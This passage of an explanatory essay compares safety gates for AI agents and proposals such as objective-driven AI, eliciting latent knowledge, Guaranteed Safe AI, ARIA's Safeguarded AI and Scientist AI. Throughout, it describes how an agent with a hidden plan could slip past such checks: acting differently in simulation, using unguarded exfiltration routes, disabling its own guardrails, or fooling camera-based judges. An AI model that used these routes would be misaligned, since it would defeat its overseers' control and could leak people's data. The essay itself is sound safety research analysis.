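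This makes gatekeeper less restrictive, but its guarantee then depends on the agent behaving as predicted. In these simulations the controller is a known formula, so the filter can predict what it will do. An agent with a hidden plan might stop halfway along the corridor, after the filter has approved the move and before the robot can escape. Model predictive shielding blocks more harmless actions, but it requires only the agent's next step.

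The same trade-off appears across the four checks. All of them need a model and a constraint that include the harm, and they differ in what else they need:

| Check | What it needs | How it fails when the plan is hidden | Cost in blocked harmless actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-reading | A complete record that the agent follows | The record leaves out the harmful action | Usually low, but it may block an agent for a plan it considered and rejected |
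| Policy-conditioned | A copy that acts in simulation as the agent does in reality | The copy acts safely and the agent does not | Low with an accurate simulation, higher if errors make the copy act badly |
| Recoverability | A working fallback and a gate before every later action | The agent acts through a route that bypasses the gate | None with a perfect filter, often high with a limited fallback |
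| All-continuations | A complete list of the agent's possible actions | The agent can do something missing from the list | High, because any possible harmful continuation is enough to block an action |

### Does the agent act the same way in simulation?

A policy-conditioned check is an attractive compromise because it blocks fewer actions than an all-continuations check and doesn't need a readable plan. But it works only if the simulated agent behaves much like the real one.

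Simulation is difficult partly because, as Chung and colleagues point out, the world model has to generate the same kind of input that the agent normally receives. This is easier for agents such as Dreamer, which read latent states, than for a car that reads camera images. They suggest that simulation may be unsuitable for real-world driving for this reason. For a language-model agent, the simulator would have to write realistic web pages, files and command output.

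Language models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each. The simulated copy of the agent could also behave differently without detecting the test. For example, suppose the agent chooses "finish" only when the folder contains real customers' names, and the simulation uses invented ones. The copy will choose "undo" in every run, so extra runs will give no more information about what the agent will do with the real folder.

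More runs do help catch behaviour that is random and rare. If the agent chooses "finish" once in 100 visits to B, 20 runs miss it 82% of the time, while 300 runs miss it 5% of the time. Latent shielding uses at most 20 rollouts, so it could easily miss such an action, however severe the harm.

A harmful simulated run is therefore more informative than a harmless one, although it can be a false alarm. Chung and colleagues warn that operators may shut down an agent because of a predicted action it would never have taken.

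The gate can reduce the difference between simulation and reality by carrying out the simulated actions itself. If the simulated agent chose "prepare, undo", the gate would perform those two actions without asking the agent again. But the agent must not be able to act between them. If it can still use the script on the other computer, it can send the records before the gate deletes the copy.

### Limiting what the agent can do outside the gate

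Designers can avoid much of this uncertainty by blocking the ways an agent can bypass the gate. In the example, they could disable the script or make all outgoing traffic pass through the gate. "Finish" would then need approval, so a recoverability check could once again safely allow "prepare".

Limits on access can also help when the model is wrong. An agent that can't read the customer records can't leak them, even if the model is wrong about the recipient. Designers only have to decide that the agent doesn't need the records for its task; they don't have to predict its plan or the particular harm.

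But leaving even one route open can defeat the gate. Suppose there are ten ways to send data out and the gate covers nine. If accidental leaks are equally likely to use any of the ten, the gate stops 90% of them. An agent that searches for a way out may find the uncovered one and use it every time.

The main objection is that useful agents need wide powers. A programming agent has to run code, install packages and use the internet. A single approved command, such as "run this script", can lead to thousands of further actions. If the gate checks only the command, those actions bypass it. If it checks every file access and network connection separately, it has more control, but each action may look harmless on its own. If it rejects every script it can't fully analyse, it will block most useful scripts.

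This is a strong objection to giving every agent the same narrow powers, but designers can set different limits for different tasks. An agent that summarises customer complaints needs the records but may not need the internet. An agent that books travel needs the internet but not the records. The leak in the example requires both kinds of access, so designers can prevent it by never giving one agent both at the same time, as long as the two agents can't pass data to each other.

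Some jobs, such as answering customers by email, require an agent both to read customer records and to send information out of the company. The gate then has to check the content and recipient of every message, and a mistake in its model can let a harmful message through.

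## Proposals to vet the plans of highly capable AI

A gate that reads outgoing messages has to predict the effects of each message. This is much harder when the sender is more capable than the people who built the gate, because they may not understand the sender's actions or think of every harm it could cause. Four bodies of work address this problem, and they differ mainly in where the world model comes from.

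| Proposal | Who supplies the world model | What the check judges | What it assumes about the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective-driven AI | The agent, which learns it | The agent's own candidate plans | It acts only on plans that its built-in costs have scored |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | The agent, which learns it | Answers to questions about a predicted future | Its predictor represents the facts that matter |
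| Guaranteed Safe AI | People, with help from AI | The agent or its outputs | Nothing about its goals, but the model has to cover its effects |
| Scientist AI | A separate AI designed to have no goals | Each proposed action | It is no more capable than the predictor |

### Objective-driven AI

In 2022 Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at Meta, proposed an agent that plans its actions in a learned world model. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes a design with six modules. In slides by LeCun (2023), a perception module estimates the state of the world, the world model predicts later states, and the actor searches for the best sequence of actions. The cost module computes "discomfort", and a short-term memory stores past states with their costs. A configurator sets up the other modules for the task. Every module is differentiable, so the agent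 can calculate how a small change to an action would change the predicted cost, and use this to improve its plan step by step.

The cost has one part for the task and another for guardrails. Suppose a kitchen robot has to carry a knife to the counter. Each second adds 1 to the cost, and a guardrail adds 100 if the blade comes near a person. The direct route takes 4 seconds but passes someone, so its cost is 104. A detour that avoids people takes 9 seconds, so its cost is 9 and the robot chooses it. The guardrail costs are fixed, so training the robot for a new task doesn't weaken them.

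LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, describes such systems as "steerable and safe". He argues that their design makes them safe because the agent can act only by minimising its objective functions, so the guardrails apply to every decision, even in situations its training never covered. A policy that has only learned safe habits might not follow them in those situations.

The main reply is that this moves the hard problem into the cost module. The guardrail has to detect a person in the world model's latent state. If the world model keeps learning, its code for a person can change, and a fixed formula may no longer measure the distance to a person. Designers could instead train the cost module on examples of harm, but the planner's search would then favour plans whose harm the module underestimates. The knife rule is fairly easy to state, but a capable assistant would also need a guardrail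 against manipulating people, which is much harder to define.

An agent might also interfere with its own guardrails. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a sufficiently capable agent trained to maximise reward would take control of the mechanism that delivers the reward if it had the chance. Whether this applies to LeCun's design depends on how the agent scores imagined futures. If the present cost module scores every predicted state, planning to switch the module off gains the agent nothing, because the predicted harm that follows still gets a high cost. But the slides also include a critic, which estimates later costs. If the critic learns from the memory of past costs, it may predict the costs that the module will record, and so predict no cost once the module is off.

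The design also assumes that all the agent's planning happens where the costs apply. A large perception module or actor might learn to plan internally, as DRC did. If designers train the actor to imitate earlier plans so that it can act faster, the costs don't apply to those quick actions either.

A defender could answer that designers would add and test guardrails while agents are still weak, as engineers do with other machines. This works for mistakes that weak agents also make. The evidence so far comes from much simpler planners, such as SafeDreamer, which greatly reduced violations in simulation but did not eliminate them. In these tests, violations were collisions and similar events, so the results provide little evidence about guardrails for harms that are hard to define.

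### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even a planner with an excellent world model can choose a harmful plan if the judge sees only part of the prediction. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond.

The AI operates a vault full of machinery that is too complicated for people to control. Its predictor uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People rate some of these predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI carries out the sequence whose video has the best predicted rating.

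Suppose one sequence of actions stops a thief, while another lets the thief take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. Both predicted videos appear to show the diamond on its pedestal, so people rate them equally, and the AI may choose either. But the predictor must have represented the trick in some form to predict the second video. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train a model to report such facts, which they call latent knowledge.

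They start with a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions. People train it on simple cases where they are confident of the answer, and hope it also answers truthfully in cases they can't follow. This training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in the room, the translator finds the diamond in that record and reports whether it is on the pedestal. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The table shows how each would answer "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

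| Predicted video | What really happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond on the pedestal | The diamond is there | Yes | Yes |
| Empty pedestal | The thief has taken it | No | No |
| Diamond on the pedestal | The thief has taken it and fooled the camera | No | Yes |

The training cases resemble the first two rows, so both reporters get a perfect score. Training may produce either one, and the difference appears only when the AI finds a trick that people can't detect. Labeling mistakes can favor the human simulator. If people mislabel 5 of 1,000 videos, the direct translator matches 995 labels, while a human simulator that copies the mistakes matches all 1,000.

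More sensors would help, as the infrared camera did by solving the problem with the pan of wax, but nothing in that kitchen was trying to fool the camera. Christiano and colleagues recommend having many independent sensors but don't want to depend on them, because a capable planner might find a sequence of actions that fools them all.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for a training method that works even in the worst case. One researcher proposes a method, and another tries to describe a situation in which it fails. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives an example from a contest for new ideas. The human simulator gives the same answer in the first and third rows of the table, while the direct translator distinguishes them, so one proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses that state as a source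 of randomness, so that its answers vary a great deal without tracking what happened to the diamond.

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues expected to make significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. A later project description, EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, still says there is no surefire way to recover what a model knows. The Sokoban probes and the Jacobian lens are relevant progress. But the probes had to be trained on correct answers, and in the vault example nobody can supply these for the cases that matter most. The lens doesn't need correct answers, but the single words it produces are too vague to show whether a plan is harmful.

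### Guaranteed Safe AI

Designers can build a separate world model that people can inspect, instead of examining the agent's own. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines a family of methods that do this with three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable. The verifier then proves that the AI meets this specification in the world model, or bounds the probability of a violation, in a form that anyone can check. These methods don't depend on how developers built the AI or whether they understand its inner workings.

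The paper argues that tests alone can't give such assurance for powerful AI, because testers may miss a failure and an AI may behave differently when it detects a test. It compares the present situation with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but a deeper theory of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Level 0 has no world model, and Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings people can't inspect, such as Dreamer's. At Level 2 an AI generates models of cause and effect, which people compare with models from the scientific literature. At Level 3 experts audit the whole model, and at Level 4 there is a proof that the model is consistent with the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification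 holds in every possible world. One system can combine several levels, for example by using a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

The obvious objection is that the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells. They give three answers to the objection.

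One is that the model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose it is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and a proof shows that the AI stays safe for $n$ steps in the model. The AI then stays safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.1% and the AI takes 1,000 steps, the guarantee is only 37%. A 99% guarantee would require an error rate of about one in 100,000 steps. The formula also requires a limit on $\epsilon$ that holds for this particular AI, even if the AI searches for the model's errors.

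They also argue that an AI can seriously threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which means that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a dangerous AI needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful plan using a model made in advance. The AI's own model might also be accurate but impossible for people to audit.

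Their last answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Writing the assumptions down is worthwhile because people can then examine and test them, but the resulting guarantee may still be too weak to be useful.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could list a set of things a person might do, without probabilities, and that the verifier could require safety for all of them. This avoids having to predict anyone's behaviour, but it has the same drawback as an all-continuations check. If the model includes every way a reader could react to an AI's email, some reaction will lead to harm, and the verifier will reject nearly every email.

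The specification is just as difficult in open-ended settings. Engineers can define "the drone stays inside this region", but "the chatbot never gives harmful advice" is harder to define because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI* points out that the approach avoids the problem of eliciting latent knowledge but still has to solve the problem of ontology, connecting human concepts to the states of a model. In the vault, an auditor could read where every particle is but would still need a rule for which arrangements count as the diamond being safe.

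In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, the host of The Cognitive Revolution interviews Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, two of the paper's authors. He calls general world models and specifications open research problems, and says both guests see the approach as one part of a broader portfolio.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test these ideas in a programme with a budget of £59 million. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, describes its original aim, a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI operate only within agreed limits. The plan had three steps:

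1. AI systems help experts to write a mathematical model of one application, such as an electricity grid, and a specification of safety. People audit both.
2. Developers train a controller for the grid in a way that makes it easier to verify.
3. Another AI searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification, and a small program, itself formally verified, checks the proof.

People have to trust the model and the specification, but not the AI that finds the proof, because the checker rejects faulty proofs. Dalrymple wanted to demonstrate the method in at least one narrow field where its full use would be worth billions of pounds, and to persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

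ARIA has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. He expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon, and thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed. ARIA also cancelled the second phase of its work on physical applications such as grids, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. ARIA says rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which matters because a gatekeeper protects only against AI that people choose to put behind it.

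Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, redirects £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann, who now directs the programme, judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme will instead try to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It ends in late 2027.

The best evidence that proofs can protect real machines comes from HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA that predates Safeguarded AI. In HACMS, verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Within Safeguarded AI, ARIA highlights a project on pharmaceutical supply chains, whose team interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes they described. This is useful groundwork, but it doesn't test whether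 a gatekeeper can limit the probability of harm from an autonomous AI.

Software is easier to verify because a proof about a program needs a model of the computer it runs on, not of patients or voters. Shifting the focus to software therefore avoids the objection about modelling society without answering it. Verified software could still help contain an agent with a hidden plan by closing some of the routes the agent might use to bypass its gate. The leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for internet connections.

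### Scientist AI

If people can't write a model of everything an AI might affect, they could train a separate AI to predict harm from its actions. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls his version Scientist AI. It would answer questions with probabilities and have no goals of its own. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and block the action if the estimate is above a threshold.

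*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* divides the system into a world model, which generates theories about how the world works, and an inference machine, which uses them to answer questions. If $D$ is the available data, each theory $T$ gets the weight

$$P(T \mid D) \propto P(D \mid T)\,P(T)$$

The first factor measures how well the theory explains the data. The second, the prior, favours short theories and halves for every extra bit needed to write the theory down. The probability of harm from action $a$ is then the weighted average

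$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(\text{harm} \mid a, T)$$

Suppose an agent proposes to release a new chemical into a river. Two theories of equal length explain the data equally well, but one puts the risk of serious harm at 0.1% and the other at 60%. The average is about 30%, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1% blocks the release. A network trained in the usual way might learn only the first theory and approve it. But if the theory that predicts harm were 10 bits longer, it would have about a thousandth of the other's weight, the average would fall to 0.16%, and the guardrail would allow the release. A theory's length depends on the language in which the AI writes it, so the choice of language can change the result. The paper treats that choice as an open question.

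The paper also describes a stricter rule for cases in which the meaning of "harm" is unclear. The rule blocks an action if any plausible interpretation of the safety specification gives a probability of violation above the threshold. Suppose one of ten equally plausible interpretations gives a 5% probability and the other nine give zero. The average is 0.5%, which passes a 1% threshold, but the stricter rule blocks the action.

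### What would make the estimate trustworthy

An AI that answers questions can still influence the world through its answers, and the design tries to prevent this. The training objective has one correct probability for every consistent question, regardless of what people do with the answer. The system keeps no memory between questions. Operators can also ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer, which prevents self-fulfilling predictions. A question that contradicts the data has no single correct probability, so operators have to detect and reject such questions.

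Only a perfectly trained system would have exactly these properties. A real one approximates the sum over theories with a neural network. More computation makes its answers more accurate, and confidence intervals can show how far off they may be. If the estimated risk is 0.5% but the interval reaches 2%, a cautious guardrail with a 1% limit blocks the action. But the interval may not account for an important theory that the search never found. The paper acknowledges that considering every valid theory would take more computation than anyone could have, and proposes including at least all existing scientific theories.

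The predictor also has to distinguish what is true from what people write. Scientist AI treats "someone wrote X" as an observation and "X is true" as one possible cause of it, along with others such as the writer's intentions. This is a promising way to avoid copying human errors, but the vault problem could recur in the predictor's theories. If people were right in every case in the data, "the diamond is there" and "a careful person would believe that the diamond is there" explain their statements equally well. Scientist AI's preference for short theories is supposed to separate the two, but this is untested.

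When the paper appeared, researchers had tried these training methods only on specialised theories that networks much smaller than frontier models could generate. The paper presents the full design as a long-term research plan. In the short term, it proposes fine-tuning an existing frontier model into a guardrail, which would provide weaker assurance. In both cases the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so developers would have to improve the guardrail whenever they improve the agent.

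Hidden plans are still hard to detect. When the agent in the earlier example asks to copy customer records to a shared folder, Scientist AI has to estimate the probability that the agent will leak them. One theory is that the agent is harmless, and another is that it behaves well only until it finds a way around the gate. Both theories predict the same good record so far, so even thousands of harmless actions don't change their relative weight, which depends only on the prior. If the second theory takes 5 more bits to describe than the first, its weight is about 3%, and a guardrail with a 1% limit blocks the copy. If it takes 10 more bits, its weight is about 0.1%, and the guardrail allows the copy.

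The paper treats this penalty on longer theories as a protection because it makes hidden agendas unlikely within Scientist AI's own theories. But the same penalty can lead the guardrail to underestimate a deceptive agent. Deception may need few extra bits to describe, though, since the paper argues that it follows naturally from maximising reward. Better evidence would make the guardrail depend less on the prior. Tests that give the agent a real opportunity to leak data, or probes of its activations, could produce results that the two theories predict differently.
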